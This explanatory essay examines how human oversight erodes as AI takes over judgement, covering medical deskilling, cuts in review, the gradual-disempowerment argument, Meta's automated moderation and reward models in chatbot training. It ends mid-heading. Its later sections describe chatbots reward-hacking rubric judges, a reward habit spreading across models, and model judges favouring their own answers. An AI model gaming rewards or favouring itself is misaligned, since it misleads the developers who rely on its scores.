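Some of the most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

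According to The Hospitalist, four centres in Poland introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned each colonoscopy to be done with or without it. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, in unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

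The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. Judging by the width of the interval, each period included roughly 700 examinations. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been. A comment quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) calls this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

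The random assignment rules out the possibility that doctors kept the software for difficult patients and examined the easy ones without it. But the date the software arrived was not randomly assigned, so any other change between the two periods, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could also have lowered the rate. According to a summary on Scimex, the researchers stress the limits of an observational study. One of them, Yuichi Mori, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

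Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The researchers suggest that continuous exposure makes clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma, so reduced effort seems at least as likely as lost skill. The difference matters because a doctor can regain focus as soon as the software is off but needs practice to rebuild a skill.

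The result is also not a reason to avoid the software, since numerous trials have found that it helps doctors detect more adenomas. The danger is in depending on it and then having to work without it. Telling spam from good mail takes much less training than reading a colonoscopy, so mailbox users probably lose less skill. The loss is more of a concern for specialists who investigate new kinds of fraud.

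### Cutting the checks that find little

Managers have a reason to reduce checking too, because it costs money and seems to find fewer and fewer errors. The review rate is the share of a classifier's decisions that a person examines. Suppose a company's filter makes 10,000 decisions a quarter and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. At first the review rate is 100%, and reviewers catch half of the errors, so they correct 100 and miss 100.

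Management notices that 99% of the checks led to no correction, and halves the review rate. It halves the rate again in each of the next three quarters. The reviewers pick cases at random and stay just as careful, and the filter doesn't change.

| Quarters of cuts | Review rate | Decisions reviewed | Errors found | Errors left uncorrected | Errors found per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
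| 0 | 100% | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 150 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 2,500 | 25 | 175 | 1 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1,250 | 12.5 | 187.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 625 | 6.25 | 193.75 | 1 |

After four quarters, the number of errors found has fallen from 100 to about 6, while the number left uncorrected has risen from 100 to about 194. A manager who looks only at the errors found will see an improvement and take each drop as proof that the previous cut in checking did no harm.

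The last column would have prevented this mistake. If each review costs €1, finding an error costs €100 at every review rate. If an uncorrected error costs the company more than €100, it should review everything, and if it costs less, the company should review nothing. Neither case justifies halving the reviews because the number of errors found has halved. (Partial review makes more sense when reviewers start with the most doubtful decisions, because each further check then finds less.)

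Two changes could make the figures even more misleading. If the reviewers became careless and caught only a quarter of the errors they saw, they would find about 3 in the last quarter instead of 6. Each correction would then seem to cost €200, which would give management a better argument for another cut. If instead the filter's error rate doubled to 4%, the reviewers would find 12 or 13 errors, still far fewer than the original 100, and about 388 would go uncorrected.

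The cuts also reduce the reviewers' corrections, the filter's only independent evidence of its errors, from 100 a quarter to about 6. If the filter treats every uncorrected decision as confirmed, it trains on about 194 wrong labels.

### Institutions that need people less

Companies face pressure from competitors who are making the same cuts. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that keep strict human oversight of AI to lose ground to firms that don't. They argue that pressures like this could lead people to lose control of their societies, even if no AI tries to seize it.

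The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly serve human needs today, though far from perfectly, and that nothing guarantees they always will. People keep these systems serving human needs deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

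Users can deliberately influence an email provider by moving to a competitor. They also have some influence because the filter learns from their reports, which gives the provider a reason to make reporting easy and to respond to reports. If the provider finds a way to train the filter without those reports, it no longer has that reason, although users can still leave.

The next premise is that as institutions need people less, they will respond to them less. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government that raised its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If machines also did the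 work of police and soldiers, it would have less to fear from officers who refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their income mainly from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. These governments can be more independent of their people and can buy the loyalty of elites. Rentier states are the nearest thing to a historical test of the premise, but the evidence isn't decisive. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of oil income, though it also taxes its citizens heavily and was a democracy before it found oil.

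They add that these systems already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive content, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. Losses in one area can spread to others. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend some of the money lobbying against rules that would protect them. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

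Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens to them. People might stay wealthy but have less and less say or, in the extreme version, struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues regard either outcome as an enormous loss and think it could lead to human extinction. Evidence that people stop checking filters supports the claim that human involvement will shrink, but it doesn't show that institutions will then neglect people's interests, which is a separate step in the argument.

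### Replies to the argument

One reply is that delegation frees people for harder and more interesting decisions, as calculators did by taking over long division. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to more complex ones, whereas AI may come to compete with people in nearly all mental work. The disagreement is about whether people will still do some valuable work better than machines. For spam, the optimistic reply is clearly right, since few people want to go back to sorting junk mail.

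*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives conditions under which delegation increases people's control over their lives. People must still be able to shape the goals, get reasons they can use, object and obtain a remedy, take part in the activity, and switch to an alternative if dependence becomes dangerous. A spam folder that users can open and correct meets several of these conditions. Gmail rejected Murenin's domain with hardly any explanation, so he had almost nothing specific to contest.

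*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that most people might lose influence, but probably not everyone. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and other assets, AI could invest for them, and governments could tax AI systems' income. The more likely danger is therefore that a small group of owners and officials ends up with most of the power. The notes also argue that letting AI make decisions could be very good if it reliably did what people wanted, because human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent.

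A defender of the original argument can answer that ownership has value only while a state enforces it, and that formal power can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has little say in how the government spends them. But British kings fought to keep their powers. Charles I went to war against Parliament and was executed, and Parliament later drove James II from the throne. Their history is a poor model for a loss of power that nobody notices or resists.

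In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) mainly criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but leaving out feedback that would hold it back, especially resistance. Workers displaced by machines have often fought back, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who struck for rules on AI in 2023. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so he expects developments to branch and sometimes reverse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict a global and permanent loss.

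Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early. Jedlička is right that such a state would first have to be built, probably against opposition. But his examples are less reassuring about how that opposition would turn out, since he acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived.

Others question whether a loss of influence would be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares humanity to the aristocracy, who lost relative power during the industrial revolution but did not necessarily become worse off individually. The comparison fits the milder version of the argument better than the extreme one. Aristocrats kept their legal rights and property in a society run by other humans, and it is uncertain whether people would keep either in a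 society that no longer needed them.

The reply most relevant to filters is that people can take decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation by itself doesn't permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, be able to replace the system, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond.

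*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues, on the contrary, that each time a decision bypasses people, they lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge the next one, until they have formal authority but no real power. The paper offers this as a theory, and the colonoscopy study gives at most weak support to its claim about expertise.

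The company that cut its reviews shows how both sides could be right. No law or machine prevents it from restoring full review. But it would need 16 times as many reviewers as it has now, and it would have to train them before the few who remember the work leave. It would also need a reason to start, and its own figures show only about six errors a quarter.

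## Content moderation: from human reviewers to automated decisions

Content moderation means deciding which posts, accounts and advertisements break a platform's rules. Human judgement has given way to software in much the same stages as in email spam filtering, but the judgement was that of thousands of paid reviewers rather than one user. Dates and figures are available for several of these stages, though many of the figures come from the platform companies.

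At first, human reviewers made nearly all decisions to remove posts or leave them up, usually after a user reported a post. The company could use these decisions as labels to train a classifier, then use the classifier's scores to choose which posts reviewers looked at next (the suggestion stage). Once it trusted the highest scores, it could let the classifier remove the posts that received them and wait for users to appeal (the correction stage).

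Feedback should be better in content moderation than in email. When a spam filter blocks good mail, the recipient does not see the mistake, but a platform normally tells an author that it has removed a post, and the author has reason to object. Other users can also report bad posts that the classifier missed. But a platform can show a post to fewer people without telling its author, a practice users call shadow banning. Like someone who never opens the spam folder, the author then does not learn of the mistake.

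Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, introduced automated tools against violent extremism in 2017, according to the Italian news site Key4biz. Extremist material suits automation because supporters repeatedly post the same videos, and removing them within minutes does far more good than removing them the next day. However, news reports and archives of war crimes use the same footage, and a classifier that detects it may not identify why somebody posted it. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes years of automated detection of spam and abuse, alongside moderators from companies such as Accenture who reviewed posts by hand.

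### The unplanned test of 2020

In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the large platforms sent their moderators home, where many of them couldn't do the work. YouTube and Facebook relied much more on their classifiers for several months. This gave some idea of what the reviewers had been contributing, though it wasn't a planned experiment.

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts, 600 with very high confidence and 400 with low confidence. Of the 600, 30 are legitimate, and of the 400, 160 are. Normally the platform removes the 600 automatically and sends the 400 to reviewers, who we assume make no mistakes. Without reviewers, it has to treat all 400 alike.

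| What happens to the doubtful posts | Posts removed | Legitimate posts removed | Violating posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide | 840 | 30 | 0 |
| The platform removes them all | 1,000 | 190 | 0 |
| The platform leaves them all up | 600 | 30 | 240 |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows.

YouTube mostly chose to remove videos, taking down far more in the second quarter of 2020 than in the first. Many more creators appealed, and YouTube reinstated a larger share of the appealed videos. It had warned creators to expect more removals. By September it was returning more of the decisions to human reviewers.

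Facebook removed more hate speech, for which it had expanded automated detection, but acted on less material about suicide and self-harm, which it relied on people to judge. Appeals and restored posts both fell steeply because Facebook often had nobody available to review appeals. The fall in restored posts therefore did not show that Facebook was making fewer moderation errors.

The episode is limited evidence about full automation. The platforms changed their thresholds in a hurry, people posted differently during lockdowns, and the classifiers of 2020 were much weaker than today's language models. Appeals also come only from authors who choose to object, so the share of appeals that succeed isn't the error rate for all removals.

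### Meta hands half its reviews to language models

In May 2025, Meta wrote that large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were beginning to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. An older classifier learns one category from many labelled examples and struggles with satire and changing slang. A language model can also work from the written rule, and its makers expect it to handle nuance better.

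Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to use each system only after it had consistently done better than existing methods. People would still review some content and play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against a disabled account and reports to the police. Meta reported that, in early tests, one system caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick users out of their login details, none of which any review team had caught.

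On 25 June the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests that year. According to ifeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a summary of the report, Meta planned to increase the cut to more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The change covered advertisements as well as posts and could save billions of dollars a year. People usually still handled appeals. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first half of requests to 2025 instead. Meta denied that cost was the reason and said it aimed to improve quality.

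The review requests are the cases that used to go to a person. Meta's older classifiers were already deciding many others alone, so half of the requests is less than half of all moderation decisions. The language models therefore took over part of the work that Meta had previously thought needed human judgement.

In August, a Reuters investigation described a similar company-wide plan at Meta. The Standard's *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) reports that Project OT began in January and called for AI to do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, under smaller human teams. Executives explored cutting some teams by up to 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its staff in May but called off a second round planned for November. It declined to say which units were considered for the deepest cuts, so the 60% can't be read as a plan for moderation.

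*Zuckerberg planejou substituir equipes da Meta por IA, mas projeto fracassou*, in Veja, reports that the investigation also found a 40% rise in technical and security incidents and a 70% rise in the time staff spent resolving them. These figures concern software, and automation may not be the only cause, but they suggest that fixing problems can use up some of the labour that automation saves. Meta had also installed a program that recorded American employees' clicks and keystrokes so that AI could learn their tasks, and some of them concluded that they were training their own replacements. Content moderators had already been doing so for years, because their decisions were used as training data.

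### What employees and monitoring groups report

On 25 November the Guardian published anonymous accounts from several Meta employees, which Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) summarises. Meta had cut some moderation teams by half or two thirds, leaving what one employee called "skeleton teams". The automated systems often misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Because the systems worked so much faster than people, each fault reached more users. It had also become much harder to find someone who could reverse a decision. One employee quoted in Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

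These employees should know how many colleagues they have left, but they are in a worse position to judge the error rate, because they see only the cases that went wrong and some may fear for their jobs. Still, an insider had made similar complaints to the Financial Times five months earlier, saying that the models removed or shadow-banned harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change.

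Most news reports cite a count by Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship. It recorded 210 takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. But according to Infobae, the 657 covers all platforms in 44 countries, and only 514 of those cases were on Meta's. If so, the monthly average for Meta rose nearly fivefold, from about 18 to 86. The usual comparison, which uses the 657 figure, gives a more than sixfold rise.

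Neither figure is a rate of wrongful removals. Suppose Meta mistakenly removes the accounts of 100,000 users a year, and one in 1,000 of them contacts a monitoring group. The group logs 100 cases. If press coverage then leads one in 200 to contact it, the group logs 500, although Meta has made no more mistakes. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, similarly warns in its *Quarterly Report April* (2026) that a drop in its own June figures might reflect less reporting by users instead of fewer violations. Infobae adds that the logged cases don't establish that every decision was wrong or made by AI.

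The cases include the suspension of the American protest account "No Kings" just before the midterm elections, and restrictions on profiles linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his campaign. Key4biz reports that the employees thought automation might explain some of the large-scale removals but didn't rule out political motives. Meta said claims that its enforcement was based on politics or advocacy were baseless. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because a badly trained classifier and a deliberate policy could remove the same posts.

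### Judging "13 percent fewer mistakes"

Meta told the Guardian, in a reply Dupré quotes, that it had long used AI to enforce its rules and had begun experimenting with more advanced systems earlier in the year. It said its latest tests showed that on average these systems made "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users could appeal decisions they thought were wrong.

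If the tests were sound, this is a real improvement, since simply lowering a threshold wouldn't normally find more violations and also cut mistakes.

Infobae points out, however, that these are internal tests without independent verification, and that the published accounts don't define a mistake or list the languages tested. The choice of languages could change the result completely. The table gives invented figures for a test on 10,000 posts.

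| Language | Posts in the test | Reviewers' mistakes | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 360 (4%) |
| Other languages | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 75 (7.5%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 435 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewers overall, as Meta reported, but 50% more in languages other than English, as its employees complained, so both claims could be true. If half of the posts on the platform are in other languages, the model would make 575 mistakes per 10,000 posts, 15% more than the reviewers.

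An average across types of content can hide weak results for some of them. In March, Meta reported over 60% fewer mistakes for sexual solicitation. If that test was comparable with the later ones, the average gain on other content must be below 13%, and for some rules the models may do worse than people.

The result of a test comparing a moderation model with human reviewers also depends on who labelled the test cases. Suppose reviewers routinely mistake a harmless phrase in one Arabic dialect for a threat, and Meta trains a model on their decisions. The model will remove posts that contain the phrase. If reviewers with the same misunderstanding labelled the test cases, those removals will count as correct, whereas specialists in the dialect would mark them as mistakes. Labels from specialists would make the test much more convincing, though it would also matter whether the reviewers in the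 comparison had enough time for each post.

It would help to know how Meta chose the cases, because a test that uses only posts already flagged leaves out violations that nobody noticed. It would also help to know how many decisions the models make compared with the people they replaced, and what share of those decisions a person still reviews. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision still makes more mistakes in total if it makes 15% more decisions, and without the review rate, outsiders cannot tell how many of those mistakes Meta would find.

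### Which feedback loops are on record

Meta's shift includes conditions for most of the loops described earlier, but the public evidence for the loops themselves is uneven.

| Mechanism | What people have reported about Meta | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking human review | Models took over about half of the review requests, and some teams lost half or two thirds of their staff | Whether the remaining reviewers still find as many errors in each 100 cases |
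| Training on past decisions | The models learned partly from reviewers' decisions | Whether the models' own verdicts also become labels |
| Missing feedback | Models have shadow-banned harmless posts | How often, and whether Meta checks a sample of them |
| Adaptation by users | Drug sellers and scammers constantly change tactics, according to Meta | Whether honest users also reword their posts to avoid removal |
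| Automation bias | Nothing specific | Whether reviewers see the model's verdict before they decide |

Only the first of these is well documented as something that has happened, and even there the numbers come from anonymous sources.

The training data is the most important gap. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the models learned, among other things, from human reviewers' decisions in appeals. If Meta keeps using such decisions, it has a feedback loop, because a model's removals determine which posts authors appeal, and the appeals supply labels for the next model. This loop can be healthy, since each label comes from a person who looked again at a decision the author disputed. However, it provides little information about posts the model wrongly left up, and none about authors who gave up.

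The danger would grow if Meta also trained on verdicts that nobody had reviewed. If people supplied only a tenth of the new labels, roughly what a 90% cut in human review would leave, the original bias could grow up to tenfold under Taori and Hashimoto's limit. There is no report that Meta does this, and its experienced engineers have good reason to avoid it. But training only on reviewed verdicts will become more expensive as people make fewer of the decisions.

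Meta had used Google's Gemini models for moderation, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Two models trained on the same decisions can make different errors, so test results for one may not apply to the other.

### The case for automation

People can't review everything posted on Meta's platforms. At half a minute each, a million posts would take more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts, and Meta says its task involves billions of pieces of content. Some violations are also hard for a reviewer to see. In one of Meta's examples, somebody logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looks harmless on its own, but the system recognised the combination as account theft. Scammers and drug sellers keep changing their tactics, so a slow decision may protect nobody, just as a slow update fails against a spam campaign.

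Automation could also extend moderation to people who have had little of it. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The employees' complaint about errors outside English concerns accuracy, so it doesn't refute this claim about coverage. In a language with no reviewers, even a mediocre model may catch some scams, though it may also remove legitimate posts that would previously have stayed up.

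Content moderation also harms moderators. Meta outsourced much of this work to Kenya, where contract workers have sued the company. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, they said they had developed post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental health problems after watching disturbing posts for $1.50 an hour. Dupré notes that critics have called Sama, Meta's longtime contractor there, a "sweatshop". Meta considers repetitive review of graphic content better suited to technology, and it is hard to argue that people should keep doing this work merely as a check on the software.

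Automation would not end reviewers' exposure to disturbing material, since people still have to label examples of it to train and test the models. Higher pay, shorter shifts and proper psychological care would also reduce the harm. More importantly, this argument supports automating the review of graphic violence and abuse, because viewing it harms people, but it doesn't support automating decisions about satire or political speech, where employees say the models fail. Meta's reported target of more than 90% applies only to some types of content, and whether it is sensible depends heavily on which ones.

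The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, has had to adjust its position to these changes. In April 2020 it argued that the platforms' emergency automation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal against. Six years later, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) accepts in its title that the automation will not be temporary. York and McSherry's second article, published three days later, demands that "accountability must keep pace". It opens with documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen and what it calls a "jarring statistic" about mistakes by Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content.

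If automation is permanent, appeals matter much more than they did when a person made the original decision. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that advises it on content, recommended on 4 June 2026 that the company explain account suspensions more clearly and make appeals more effective, with human review in difficult cases. Users in some places also have a legal right to appeal. Infobae reports that only 98 of the 296 Repro Uncensored cases in which the user was known to have appealed had a documented reply, and nobody knows how many of those replies came from a person.

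## Learned judges that replace human raters in AI training

Companies that train chatbots have a problem much like the email user's. People can tell a good answer from a bad one, but chatbots write far too many answers to judge by hand. Developers began by asking people which answers were better, then trained a model to predict their choices. Some now also use a model to produce the ratings used to train it.

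### Turning comparisons into scores

Human raters typically see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which reads an answer and gives it a score, r. They fit it so that the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes this formula as standard. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as a's score rises further above b's.

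Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in 3 of 4 comparisons, and B to C in 2 of 3. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the model scores A 1.10 (ln 3) above B, and B 0.69 (ln 2) above C. A is therefore 1.79 above C, and the model predicts that people would prefer A to C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

A reward model is a neural network, so it can score text that nobody has rated. Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Either way, the reward model soon scores many more answers than people see.

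### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model overrates some answers, and choosing the highest-scoring answers tends to select them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much damage this does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons, optimised a chatbot against those smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

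The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning respectively, the gain in gold score followed

d × (α − β × d) and d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, best-of-n sampling gives these results:

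| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it with up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one checked only against the data used to choose it.

The researchers attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to favour length without limit. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers to questions that needed short ones. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

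Gao and colleagues point out that human raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Their experiment uses the gold model in place of human raters, so it can't capture the error this adds.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best answers is what matters, because optimisation concentrates there. A reward model that is accurate on average can still fail if it ranks those answers badly.

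Collecting more labels helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the preferences. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M) for M comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%, and doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons. The exact curve is uncertain, since log M without the square root fitted nearly as well, but linear growth in M fitted far worse.

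### Letting a model do the comparing

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced some human raters with a language model. They wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests without becoming evasive. They wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. For each pair of answers, they showed the model one principle and asked which answer was less harmful.

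The resulting training data contained 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by the model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people, so the model supplied 57% of the labels. Bai and colleagues then trained a reward model on the mixture in the usual way. They call the approach AI feedback.

Replacing tens of thousands of private ratings, which nobody could read and summarize, with 16 written principles lets anyone see what the training aims for and object to it. A developer can also change the goal by rewriting a principle instead of paying for new ratings.

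Crowd workers rated the new assistant as less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the older human labels came from a period when raters tended to reward evasive answers, whereas the workers judging the final assistants had instructions to prefer non-evasive ones. The result shows that AI feedback can work, and that human labels can carry a flaw in the raters' instructions into a model.

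Too much training caused trouble here as well. The assistant could become overly harsh, or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Labels that recorded the feedback model's uncertainty, such as "70% likely to be better", worked much better than a plain yes or no. This fits Taori and Hashimoto's argument that a model does less damage by preserving uncertainty in its labels than by always picking the likelier one.

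### Learning to satisfy the judge

A language model can also score each answer directly during training. Developers give it a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to that question, and it checks which criteria the answer meets. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists uses of this method in instruction following, creative writing, healthcare, science and research reports.

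In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of using a cheap judge. They trained a chatbot on medical and scientific questions and had three leading models from different companies recheck the judge's decisions. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but all three models rejected.

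| Judge used in training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. For example, an answer might give a drug's dose but omit its main side effect. Training with the weaker judge made the chatbot produce more and more answers like this.

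A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), even when training used the stronger judge, judges that saw no rubric preferred the chatbot's pre-training version on 78.4% of questions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained chatbot's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence on medical questions. The chatbot's score from the judge used in training climbed to 72%, while its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then declined. Using the stronger judge throughout would have cost 20 times as much. Instead, they left out a random 30% to 50% of the scoring criteria at each training step, so that the chatbot couldn't rely on satisfying any particular one. For their largest model, this raised the stronger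 judge's late-training score by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, though the score still fell from its peak.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a loop in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. Much of the increase came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

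A reward meant to encourage a playful style caused the model's habit of using the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to give answers with either word a higher score than other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes this to developers reusing some of a model's answers as training examples, which can carry a rewarded habit into the next round of data and strengthen it. OpenAI found many examples containing the two words in the training data for GPT-5.5.

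OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. No test score had revealed the problem. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Goblins are easy to spot and mostly harmless, but the same loop could strengthen a slight tendency to flatter users or sound too certain, which would be much harder to notice.

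### Favouritism in model judges

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarises research showing that language models used as judges can prefer an answer because of its position, length or emotional tone. They can also favour their own answers. This self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that gives its own answers the highest marks may have written the best ones, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out.

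Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by comparing each judge's scores with human ones. Nine models answered 596 questions and then scored all 5,364 answers, and three trained people rated each answer too. In simplified form, the researchers' model is

judge's score = b × human score + bonus for the judge's own answers

In their example, b is 0.8 and the bonus is 0.25. If people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.4 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

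GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored their own answers too high, and GPT and Claude judges did the same for other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The biases in favour of a judge's own answers or family were generally small, but so were the differences between good models. A gap of 0.02 between two leading models was about the size of the bias, so the bias could change which one ranked first. These are older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

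*UDA* (2025) found a wider spread on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user questions, where judges' preference for their own answers ranged from −38% to +90%. It measured judges against one another instead of against people, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. In training, a judge that favours its own model family could gradually push a different model towards writing like that family, whether or not people like the style.

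### "Human" labels written by a model

Replacing a model judge with paid workers doesn't guarantee human judgement. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text.

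Using language models saved the workers time and raised their earnings. The researchers caution that the figure may not apply to tasks that suit language models less well. Choosing the better of two answers takes only a click, so workers gain less by handing it over to a model. But language models have become much better and easier to use since 2023.

A developer who buys human labels to check a model may unknowingly receive labels produced by another model. Fewer of the labels are then independent of the model being checked than the developer has recorded, as happens when reviewers copy a filter's verdicts.

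### The case for model judges

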